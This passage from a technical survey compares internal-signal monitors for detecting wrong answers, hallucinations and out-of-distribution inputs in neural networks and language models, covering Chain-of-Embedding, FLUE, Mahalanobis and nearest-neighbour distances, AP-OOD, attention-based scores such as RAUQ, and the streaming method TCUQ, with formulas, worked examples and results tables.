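|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.590 |

Computing the score took about a millisecond, compared with 12.6 seconds to generate an answer. The one conspicuous failure was CoE-R's score of 0.384 for Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics. CoE-C scored 0.772 in the same test, although both use the same lengths and angles.

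Later tests suggest that this was not due to chance. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) ran Chain-of-Embedding on newer models, most of which write out long reasoning before they answer. The table gives AUROC on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last column gives results for a method that treats shorter responses as safer.

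| Model | CoE-R | Average update length | Maximum probability | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

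CoE-R was worse than guessing on four of the seven models. Reversing the score for Qwen3-8B would give 0.71, but an operator would need labelled answers to know to reverse it. CoE-R and plain update length, which is averaged over individual tokens and not scaled, fell on opposite sides of 0.5 for every model. So whether a long path appears to indicate a correct answer can depend on how the monitor averages and scales the path length.

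Long reasoning may be part of the cause, because averaging over thousands of tokens obscures what happened at the important ones. It can't be the whole cause, since SmolLM3 also reasons at length and CoE-R works on it. Token count outperformed CoE-R on six of the seven models. Furuya and Tanimura's own score, which combines changes between layers with changes between successive tokens, clearly outperformed token count only on Qwen3-8B, but it still predicted errors among Qwen3-4B answers of similar length.

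Different papers also use the name CoE-C for different formulas. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) applies Chain-of-Embedding to the keys and values that a decoder stores for attention, but its version of CoE-C uses the angle as the imaginary part of a complex number, so larger angles raise the score. Results for the two versions are therefore not interchangeable.

*ICR Probe* (2025) introduces a related score that measures how much the model's components contribute to each layer's update. Without the paper's trained probe, the score detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.745 on Llama-3 and 0.731 on Gemma-2. Those figures come from the best layer of each model, layer 10 in one and layer 21 in the other, and finding the best layer requires labels.

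### FLUE: from similar layers to output entropy

Gao, Gong and colleagues, in *FLUE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, try to connect hidden states to the entropy of the output. For discrete variables, the starting point is a standard inequality between the entropy of the next token $y$ and that of a late hidden state $h$:

$$H(y) \le H(h) + H(y\mid h).$$

If the last term, $H(y\mid h)$, is small, the entropy of the hidden state is an approximate upper bound on the entropy of the prediction. Gao and colleagues assume that it is small near the end of the network, where the hidden state almost determines the output. But the model computes its output distribution from the final hidden state, so at that point $H(y\mid h)$ is the output entropy. The assumption therefore fails when the model is unsure, which is when a monitor needs the bound.

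A single pass yields only one hidden state per layer, so FLUE has to add randomness. It selects consecutive late layers whose hidden states have pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75 and mixes them using random weights that sum to one, drawn separately for each output coordinate. If two layers give a token logits of 2 and 3, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 produce 2.7, and another draw of weights produces a different value. Ten such draws replace ten runs with dropout. If the layers give identical values, every draw is the same, so FLUE in effect measures how much similar layers differ.

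The FLUE paper proves that FLUE's samples match dropout's in a limit where the layers become perfectly similar and the random weights become equal. In that limit the mixing adds no randomness, so the proof helps little in judging the spread that FLUE reports in practice.

FLUE scores a whole answer by passing the token scores through a learned sequence model, so this part of the method is an auxiliary network. Averaged over eight models, FLUE's AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy, but on arithmetic word problems FLUE's was 0.77 and semantic entropy's was 0.87. One test run took 15 minutes with FLUE and 76 with semantic entropy. On Llama 3.1 8B, FLUE's AUROC fell below 0.67 on four of the five datasets, while semantic entropy stayed above 0.74 on all five. The comparison leaves out the log-probability of the greedy answer, so it doesn't show whether mixing layers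 adds anything to ordinary output confidence.

### Smooth errors and rough successes

An unfamiliar input can still pass smoothly through the layers. A newsgroup post on an unknown topic has the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary as posts on known topics, so the layers may map it to the nearest known topic without abrupt changes. That would explain BLOOD's weak results on new classes.

Hidden states can even move less for wrong answers than for right ones. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) follows the final layer's hidden state from one reasoning step to the next. Early on, the state moved equally far in right and wrong solutions. Between the last step and the answer marker, the cosine distance was on average 0.06 lower for wrong solutions. This is movement along the text rather than through the layers, but it is consistent with the shorter detours that Wang and colleagues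 found for wrong answers from Qwen2-7B.

Curth and colleagues found that some larger models use more layers on harder questions, so hidden states can follow a rough path across layers when a question is difficult but familiar.

One remedy is to flag unusually short paths as well as unusually long ones. The monitor would need reference paths from familiar inputs, ideally grouped by task and difficulty, since a path that is normal for a ten-step problem could be abnormal for a lookup. It would also need new reference paths after each round of fine-tuning, because BLOOD's results show how much fine-tuning changes the upper layers.

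## Distance from training features, and attention patterns

A monitor with a record of training features can measure how far a new input's feature vector lies from them. It needs only one vector per input, usually the pooled token after the last layer, rather than the hidden state at every layer. Unlike output confidence, this distance can change even when the logits do not. Monitoring attention patterns requires no stored record, because the forward pass already computes how much each token attends to the others.

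### From class means to the Mahalanobis score

Suppose the feature vectors $h$ of each class $c$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features spread and which of them vary together. In $d$ dimensions, the log-density of an input under class $c$ is

$$\ln p(h\mid c) = -\tfrac12 (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - \tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma - \tfrac d2\ln 2\pi.$$

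The last two terms are the same for every input and class, so they cannot affect a ranking. Dropping them and the factor of $-\tfrac12$ leaves the squared Mahalanobis distance. The monitor uses its value for the closest class:

$$\mathrm{MD}(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

Each mean is an average over the training examples of one class. The covariance matrix pools the deviations from those means over all $N$ examples:

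$$\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^{\top}.$$

For example, suppose a class has two features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4.

| Input | Features | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Share of familiar inputs at least as far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 2 | 37% |
| B | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 | 2% |

Euclidean distance wrongly ranks A as less familiar than B. The two features normally rise and fall together, as they do in A, while B combines a high value with a low one. The monitor therefore has to account for the covariance between the features. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would not correct the ranking, because both features have the same standard deviation.

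The same score has a second form, which is easier to interpret. Let $y_i$ be the deviation from the class mean along the $i$-th principal direction of the familiar data, and $\lambda_i$ the variance in that direction. Then

$$\mathrm{MD} = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the example, the variance is 9 along the diagonal where A lies and 1 along the diagonal where B lies, so A scores 18/9 = 2 and B scores 8/1 = 8. A small deviation can therefore produce a high score if familiar inputs hardly vary in that direction.

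### Why it works on fine-tuned encoders

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tests the score on requests to digital assistants. The classifier picks the action the user wants from a fixed list, and the monitor should catch requests that fit no action on the list. The table gives AUROC for RoBERTa and a convolutional network (CNN).

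| Dataset | RoBERTa: maximum probability | RoBERTa: Mahalanobis | CNN: maximum probability | CNN: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.937 | 0.871 |

The gains for RoBERTa look small because maximum probability already did well. On CLINC150, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar requests, the share of unfamiliar requests accepted fell from 12.5% to 7.3%.

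Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the result to the geometry that fine-tuning produces. CLINC150 has 150 classes, and their means in RoBERTa's feature space were almost orthogonal and almost equal in length. Familiar requests lay close to the means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The familiar requests therefore occupied roughly 150 dimensions, and unfamiliar requests differed from them by deviating in the remaining dimensions. This pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the CNN.

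The distance is much less useful when an unfamiliar request resembles a familiar class. CLINC150 has a class for sending text messages, and the detector accepted a request to read one. On SNIPS, the researchers held out about a quarter of the classes at random. The results varied a lot with the split because some splits held out one of two classes with similar meanings and kept the other.

### Text generators and the background distance

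A text generator has no classes from which to compute means. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) instead fitted one normal distribution to the features of the training inputs and another to those of the training outputs. Their models were encoder-decoders, in which an encoder reads the source text and a decoder writes a summary or translation. Each feature vector was the mean of the final-layer token vectors.

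A plain distance also reacts to oddities that have nothing to do with the training domain. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for them by subtracting the distance to a background distribution:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h) = \mathrm{MD}(h) - \mathrm{MD}_0(h).$$

For a classifier, the background is all the training data without the class labels. For summarisation, Ren and colleagues used C4, a large collection of English web pages. Apart from a constant, half the relative distance is the logarithm of the background density divided by the training-domain density, so a high score means the input fits general text better than the training domain.

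Suppose both distributions have their mean at the origin. The training domain has a variance of 1 in each of two directions, and the background has variances of 1 and 25. An input at (3, 0) has a plain distance of 9 and a background distance of 9, so its relative distance is 0. An input at (0, 2.5) has a plain distance of 6.25 and a background distance of 0.25, so its relative distance is 6. The plain distance ranks (3, 0) as less familiar than (0, 2.5), and the relative distance reverses the order. But the relative distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs. It is 0 for an input at (10, 0), which resembles nothing in either dataset.

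Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles and tested whether the scores could detect other kinds of text. Their baseline was perplexity, which ranks outputs the same way as the mean log-probability of their tokens. The table gives AUROC.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Input: plain | Input: relative | Output: plain | Output: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
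| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model was more confident on them than on BBC articles. A common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". Such stock sentences are easy to predict, which may partly explain the high confidence.

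In translation, the relative distance raised the AUROC for detecting noisy Reddit comments from 0.668 to 0.943. No score detected legal texts reliably. Ren and colleagues found that nearly half of the distinct words in these texts also occurred in the training data, the highest share for any test set, which may be why the texts were hard to detect.

The relative distance was almost useless for judging summaries of familiar articles. Among BBC articles, the relative distance of outputs had a rank correlation of 0.053 with human ratings, against 0.256 for perplexity. With all the datasets combined, the correlations were 0.385 for relative distance and 0.300 for perplexity, and adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415. Much of the improvement probably comes from differences between datasets, since a score that differs between Reddit stories and BBC articles can predict a bad summary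 without any information about that particular summary.

*Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) applied scores based on the density of training features to T5 and BART, two other encoder-decoders. These scores often detected OOD inputs better than deep ensembles did across translation, summarisation and question answering.

### When one cluster is not enough

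A single normal distribution describes the training features badly if they form several clusters. *Rainproof* (2022) shows such clusters in the encoder features of translation models. Classifiers largely avoid the problem by using a separate mean for each class. For a generator with a single mean, suppose the training features lie near −5 and 5 on a line. Their mean is 0, so an input at 0 gets the lowest possible distance even though no training input is near it.

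The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. The monitor stores the training features themselves and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest one:

$$s_k(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)}\rVert.$$

Here $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector. Implementations often scale all vectors to length 1 first. In the example, the input at 0 is about 5 units from its nearest neighbours, so the monitor would flag it. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single odd or mislabelled training example, but it can raise the score of inputs from a small, legitimate cluster. The plain version uses Euclidean distance, so it ignores the correlations that distinguished A from B.

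### Storage, arithmetic and missing training data

For BERT with 150 classes, the means and the shared covariance matrix contain about 705,000 numbers, which take up less than 3 megabytes. Transforming the feature vector once and then comparing it with each class mean takes about 705,000 multiplications, while the forward pass for a 100-token text takes about 8.5 billion.

The nearest-neighbour score requires far more storage. With 100,000 training examples, the stored features contain 77 million numbers and take up about 300 megabytes, not much less than BERT itself. Comparing an input with all the stored features still takes less than 1% as much arithmetic as the forward pass. With many millions of examples, a monitor would need to use a smaller sample of them or an approximate search.

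A distance computed from the input can also save computation, because a monitor can reject a document after the encoder runs but before the model generates any output. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) timed PEGASUS on batches of 32 documents. The encoder took 28 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis score took 0.5 milliseconds, while the full run that wrote the summaries took 35 seconds.

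The requirement for suitable data is harder to meet. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, so Hofmann and colleagues computed the relative distance only when they had at least 1,024 background examples. With slightly more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but is unreliable, because dividing by a badly estimated small variance magnifies the error. In Podolskiy and colleagues' tests, a version of the distance with one mean for all classes worked better with small training sets.

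A large pretrained model's training data is hard to obtain. It is also so broad, as Hofmann and colleagues note, that text clearly outside it is hard to find. Training also has several stages, so it is unclear whether "familiar" should refer to the original web text, the later example conversations or both.

An operator can use a sample of ordinary requests instead. The distance then measures how far an input departs from normal use rather than from the training data. If an assistant has only received English requests, a Portuguese request will look unfamiliar even if the model learned Portuguese in training. An alarm may still be useful, but it is not evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

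### What averaging over tokens loses

Mean pooling can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs before the monitor computes any distance. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. The two token vectors lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Every text has a mean near (0, 0), so no distance between means can separate the two groups.

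Their method, AP-OOD, starts from another way of writing the Mahalanobis distance, as a sum of squared differences along directions $w_j$:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \sum_j (w_j\cdot\bar z - w_j\cdot\mu)^2.$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean of the token vectors $z_s$. AP-OOD replaces it with a weighted mean that differs for each direction and favours the tokens that point that way:

$$\bar z_j = \sum_s \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot z_r}}\; z_s.$$

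The method also replaces $\mu$ with the same kind of weighted mean over all familiar tokens. If $\beta$ is 0, every token has equal weight and the method reduces to mean pooling. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the two tokens of a familiar text have projections of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, which gives a pooled value of 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a projection of 0, so its pooled value is 0, which is easy to distinguish from 1.93.

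AP-OOD learns its directions by gradient descent on familiar texts while the transformer stays frozen. It needs no labelled mistakes, but its pooling is a trained component attached to the model, so it counts as an auxiliary head. In the main summarisation experiments, AP-OOD had as many parameters as the covariance matrix it replaced. Hofmann and colleagues also used outside web text to choose settings such as $\beta$.

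On summarisation inputs, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.989 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution articles, 5% of OOD texts passed with AP-OOD and 40% with the Mahalanobis distance. For CNN and Daily Mail articles alone, the shares were 13% and 92%, respectively. Most of the gain seems to come from the pooling, because the same training reached an average AUROC of 0.841 with $\beta$ set to 0 and 0.990 with $\beta$ set to 0.25.

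The gain was smaller in translation, where the average AUROC on inputs rose from 0.710 to 0.748. Perplexity reached 0.723 there, which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to most sentences having few valid translations. A flat output distribution would then indicate a problem more often than a free choice of wording. But perplexity averages only 0.46 in Ren and colleagues' results for the same eight datasets. Both teams trained a Transformer of the same basic design on the same English-French data, one for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. How useful perplexity is therefore seems to depend on the particular model as well as the task.

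The plain Mahalanobis distance also varied between the two studies. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was 0.944 in Ren and colleagues' tests and 0.627 in Hofmann and colleagues'. Ren and colleagues fitted the output statistics to human-written summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe taking features from text the decoder generated, which could explain part of the gap.

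Hofmann and colleagues also tested a small decoder, Pythia-160M, whose training data is public. Perplexity is that of the input text, since the model generated nothing. The table gives AUROC.

| Outside text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Company reports | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
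| Clinical records | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Twitter posts | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

On average, the two standard distances did worse than perplexity, even when computed with the right training data. A missing training set is therefore not the only obstacle to using them on decoders. The model is tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a modern chatbot.

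### Attention entropy and divergence

A transformer layer computes several attention patterns in parallel, each with its own attention head. These heads are part of the original model, not auxiliary heads, so reading their patterns adds nothing to the network. A method that feeds the patterns into a trained predictor does add an auxiliary head.

For one token, an attention head assigns weights $a_1,\dots,a_T$ to the $T$ tokens it can attend to. Their entropy $H(a)$ follows the same formula as that of an output distribution. It is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and $\ln T$ if it is spread evenly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from uniform attention measures the same spread in the opposite direction:

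$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,\mathrm{uniform}) = \sum_i a_i\ln\frac{a_i}{1/T} = \ln T - H(a).$$

With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the divergence is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45. The two measures rank tokens differently when text length varies. If an attention head divides its weight evenly between two tokens, the entropy is always 0.69, but the divergence is 0.69 in a text of four tokens and 6.21 in a text of a thousand.

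It is unclear how concentrated or spread out attention should be to trigger an alarm. Attention may be spread out because the model has found nothing relevant or because the answer depends on many words, and concentrated attention may fall on the right word or a misleading one. Some attention heads in decoders also put most of their weight on the first token of almost any text, so their attention is highly concentrated for reasons unrelated to the answer.

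In the earlier paper *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023) examined the shape of the whole attention pattern. They treated tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. They removed links below a threshold, raised the threshold step by step, and recorded when connected groups and loops appeared and disappeared. They trained a small neural network to turn summaries of this record into a confidence score, so the method uses an auxiliary head.

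One study measured how much a BERT classifier's accuracy improved as the monitor removed the least certain answers. When the task was to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, the score was 0.068 for maximum probability, 0.083 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.098 for the topological method, which uses attention features. The maximum possible score was 0.124. The same kind of predictor trained on hidden states scored 0.075, which suggests that the gain came from the attention features and not just the extra training.

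The Mahalanobis distance beat maximum probability on all four of their tasks, which is evidence that distance can sometimes detect wrong answers as well as unfamiliar inputs. However, it was much worse than maximum probability at detecting wrong answers on Krumpl and colleagues' image classifiers.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used the divergence from uniform attention on three decoders with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. The method averages the divergence over the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per attention head. A logistic regression fitted to labelled right and wrong answers then combines these numbers. Its penalty term pushes most of the weights to zero, so it also selects which attention heads to use.

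The AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.91 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but that result is based on only 216 examples. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 on TriviaQA and between 0.77 and 0.95 on arithmetic word problems. On TriviaQA, neither prompt length nor answer length alone predicted errors well, so length does not seem to explain that result.

These figures are for a fitted probe, so they cannot show how well raw divergence would work as an alarm. The probe uses labels to determine whether a high value for a given attention head counts for or against the answer, which theory does not settle. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the method's AUROC for one model was 0.78, while another study reported 0.55 for perplexity and 0.70 for semantic entropy. A fairer comparison would have also fitted output confidence to the same labels.

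Many attention heads evidently carry overlapping information, so the signal does not depend on a few of them. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest regression weights, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. The heads that the regression selects may therefore have no special role in the model.

### RAUQ: attention to the preceding token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, avoid fitting a probe by measuring the attention weight from each generated token to the token just before it. In one example, they asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. Its answer included a falcon, but the right answer was gloves and a dagger. One attention head in layer 29 gave high weight to the preceding token through most of the answer, but much less at "falcon".

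Averages over right and wrong answers showed the same pattern. The difference was clear in the attention head with the highest average weight on the preceding token, but mostly vanished when averaged over all heads in the layer. It was smaller for attention to the token two places back and close to zero for earlier tokens.

Their method, RAUQ, selects one attention head per layer, the one with the highest average weight on the preceding token over the whole answer. Let $a_{l,i}$ be that weight at token $i$ in layer $l$, and $p_i$ the probability of the token. RAUQ computes a running confidence:

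$$c_{l,1} = p_1, \qquad c_{l,i} = \alpha\,p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_{l,i}\,c_{l,i-1}.$$

The uncertainty of an answer with $N$ tokens is the highest value over the middle third of the layers:

$$u = \max_l\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln c_{l,i}\right).$$

The recursion carries low confidence forward, so a token that follows an earlier mistake can have low confidence even when its own probability is high. For example, take three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and $\alpha = 0.2$. If the attention weight is 0.8 at the second and third tokens, the confidences are 0.90, 0.76 and 0.66, and the uncertainty for that layer is 0.26. If the weight at the third token drops to 0.2, its confidence falls to 0.30 and the uncertainty doubles to 0.53, although no token probability has changed. For a one-token answer, RAUQ equals the negative log-probability, and attention has no effect.

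RAUQ selects attention heads without labels, but $\alpha$ still has to be set. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose 0.2 using a small set of scored answers from one model and kept that value for all models without instruction tuning. For instruction-tuned models, they used 0.9 and replaced the token probability with a confidence measure based on entropy.

They tested nine models on 12 datasets for question answering, summarisation and translation. Their main measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which reflects how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the monitor rejects up to half of all answers. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. The table gives results for two instruction-tuned models.

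| Method | gpt-oss-20b: questions | Summaries | Translation | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct: questions | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.388 | 0.162 | 0.471 | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.422 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.399 | 0.180 | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.144 | 0.478 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.373 | 0.194 | 0.437 | 0.395 | 0.152 | 0.416 |
| Attention Score | 0.111 | 0.321 | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.230 | 0.137 |
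| RAUQ | 0.406 | 0.196 | 0.525 | 0.490 | 0.150 | 0.505 |

RAUQ had the best average, 0.379, but mean token entropy was close behind at 0.365. Entropy is the relevant baseline because, with $\alpha$ at 0.9, it contributes most of RAUQ's score. On summaries, Attention Score, an earlier method that uses only attention weights, was the best of all the methods tested, but it was among the worst on the other tasks. For the four main models without instruction tuning, RAUQ's average AUROC was only 0.6% better than perplexity's (0.710).

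*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes the drop in attention as a strong sign of the model's local confidence. Vazhentsev and colleagues' ablations suggest that this signal is weak by itself. On Llama-3.1 8B without instruction tuning, Attention Score reached an average rejection ratio of 0.144 even with RAUQ's choice of attention heads, compared with 0.413 for full RAUQ. But attention did contribute, since removing it from RAUQ's formula lowered the ratio to 0.330.

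A drop in attention might also have a simpler cause than uncertainty. The second half of a name depends heavily on the first half, while the first word of a new fact depends less on the word before it. Errors are also more likely at that first word, so the drop could partly mark where facts begin. That would still help a monitor find risky tokens, but it would not distinguish correct names from incorrect ones.

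RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time, while semantic entropy added about 450%. The 0.3% figure holds only if the software makes the attention weights available, which the fastest attention code usually does not. In its standard form, RAUQ selects attention heads using the complete answer, so it cannot be used to stop a response halfway. Choosing the heads in advance would remove that limit, and choosing them with 100 validation examples per task left the average result almost unchanged.

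Most of the wrong answers that RAUQ rated as safe on TruthfulQA repeated common misconceptions. A model can easily continue text that people often repeat, so the token probabilities and the attention to the preceding word may both look normal.

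## Comparing successive inputs in a stream

The signals in the earlier sections use one input at a time. A device that detects spoken commands or films a road receives a stream, in which each input usually resembles the one before. Its monitor can store the model's recent outputs and check whether the current one is consistent with them. If the predicted label keeps changing while the scene stays the same, some of the predictions must be wrong. The comparison needs no additional forward pass because the model has already processed the earlier inputs.

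Lamaakal and colleagues built TCUQ around this idea for microcontrollers, which may have too little memory for a second copy of a model. TCUQ combines streaming versions of several signals from the earlier sections, then adds a running threshold and a limit on how often the device may refuse to answer. All the experiments use convolutional networks, and the extension to transformers is only a proposal.

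### Four signals from a short memory

The monitor keeps a buffer of recent outputs and features, 16 steps long for images and 20 for audio. At step $t$ it compares the output distribution $p_t$, the feature vector $f_t$ and the label $\hat y_t$ with those from 1, 2 and 4 steps earlier:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{predictive divergence } D_t &= \sum_{\ell\in\{1,2,4\}} w_\ell\,\mathrm{JS}(p_t,p_{t-\ell})\\
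\text{feature stability } S_t &= \tfrac13\sum_{\ell}\cos(f_t,f_{t-\ell})\\
\text{label persistence } c_t &= \tfrac13\sum_{\ell}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t=\hat y_{t-\ell}]\\
\text{low confidence } m_t &= a\,(1-p_{(1)})+(1-a)\,\bigl(1-(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

The weights $w_\ell$ are proportional to $1/\ell$, so lags 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The fourth signal uses only the current output and combines the maximum probability with the margin, measured here between probabilities instead of logits. None of the formulas uses data from more than four steps back, so most of a 16-step buffer is unused with these lags.

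A logistic formula turns the signals into one score between 0 and 1, and a second blend gives maximum probability some extra weight:

$$U_t=\sigma\bigl(w_1D_t+w_2(1-S_t)+w_3(1-c_t)+w_4m_t+b\bigr),\qquad r_t=\lambda U_t+(1-\lambda)(1-p_{(1)}).$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\lambda$ is 0.7 by default. The monitor tracks the 90th percentile of all values of $r_t$ so far. If the current value reaches that percentile, the device abstains, unless it has used up its abstention budget, which is 15% of inputs by default.

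For example, suppose a camera has been watching a cat and the classifier's output drifts towards "dog".

| | Now | 1 step ago | 2 steps ago | 4 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fox | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Divergence from now | – | 0.054 | 0.107 | 0.160 |
| Feature cosine with now | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The weighted divergence is 0.084. Feature stability averages 0.80, so instability is 0.20. The label "dog" matches none of the three earlier labels, so persistence is 0. With $a=0.5$, the low-confidence signal is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.70. With invented weights of 2, 2, 1 and 3 and $b=-3$, $U_t=\sigma(0.67)=0.66$. The smoothed score is then $r_t=0.7\times0.66+0.3\times0.5=0.61$. If the running 90th percentile is 0.55, $r_t$ exceeds it, and the device abstains if the budget allows.

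Now suppose the current output is the same as before, but the last few outputs had all been identical to it. The first three terms would be zero, $U_t$ would be 0.29 and $r_t$ would be 0.35, so the device would return "dog".

### What someone must fit and train first

Lamaakal and colleagues fit the logistic weights on a small labelled set of ordinary, corrupted and OOD examples, so the designer has to guess what kinds of shift the device will encounter.

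TCUQ also requires special training. It attaches extra classifiers, called temporal-assistance exits, to the network's intermediate layers and adds their losses to the main loss. It removes the exits before deployment, but they have already changed the weights of the remaining layers. TCUQ's formulas can be applied to any classifier that exposes its features and probabilities, but the main results do not show how well they work on a network trained without these exits.

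This complicates the comparison with the plain network too. On the MNIST digits, the plain network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy balanced across classes) was 0.910, and the TCUQ version's was 0.957. A monitor that only reads the output cannot make the labels more accurate, so the experiments partly measure a difference between the networks themselves.

### Results on small networks

The researchers tested four small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, spoken keywords, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs. To test whether the monitor detects a fall in accuracy, they ran ordinary inputs followed by corrupted ones and computed accuracy over a sliding window of 100 inputs. They counted a drop as an event when this accuracy fell more than three standard deviations below its usual mean.

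Their comparisons omit the closest earlier method, *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2025). QUTE adds several small output blocks to the end of a network and averages their predictions. These blocks stay in the deployed model, so QUTE uses auxiliary heads. The table adds QUTE's results to those for TCUQ. The first two rows give AUPRC and the others give AUROC. An early-exit ensemble averages the predictions of classifiers at several depths.

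| Test | Plain network | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble | QUTE | TCUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops, digits | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy drops, keywords | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Right vs wrong, digits | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Right vs wrong, keywords | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Right vs wrong, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
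| Right vs OOD, digits | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Right vs OOD, keywords | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Right vs OOD, CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

TCUQ's large gains over the plain network are all on digits, where the plain network's AUROC of 0.07 means it was almost always more confident about pictures of clothing than about digits. On keywords and CIFAR-10, TCUQ's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 above the plain network's. Its lead over QUTE was never more than 0.03 in the table.

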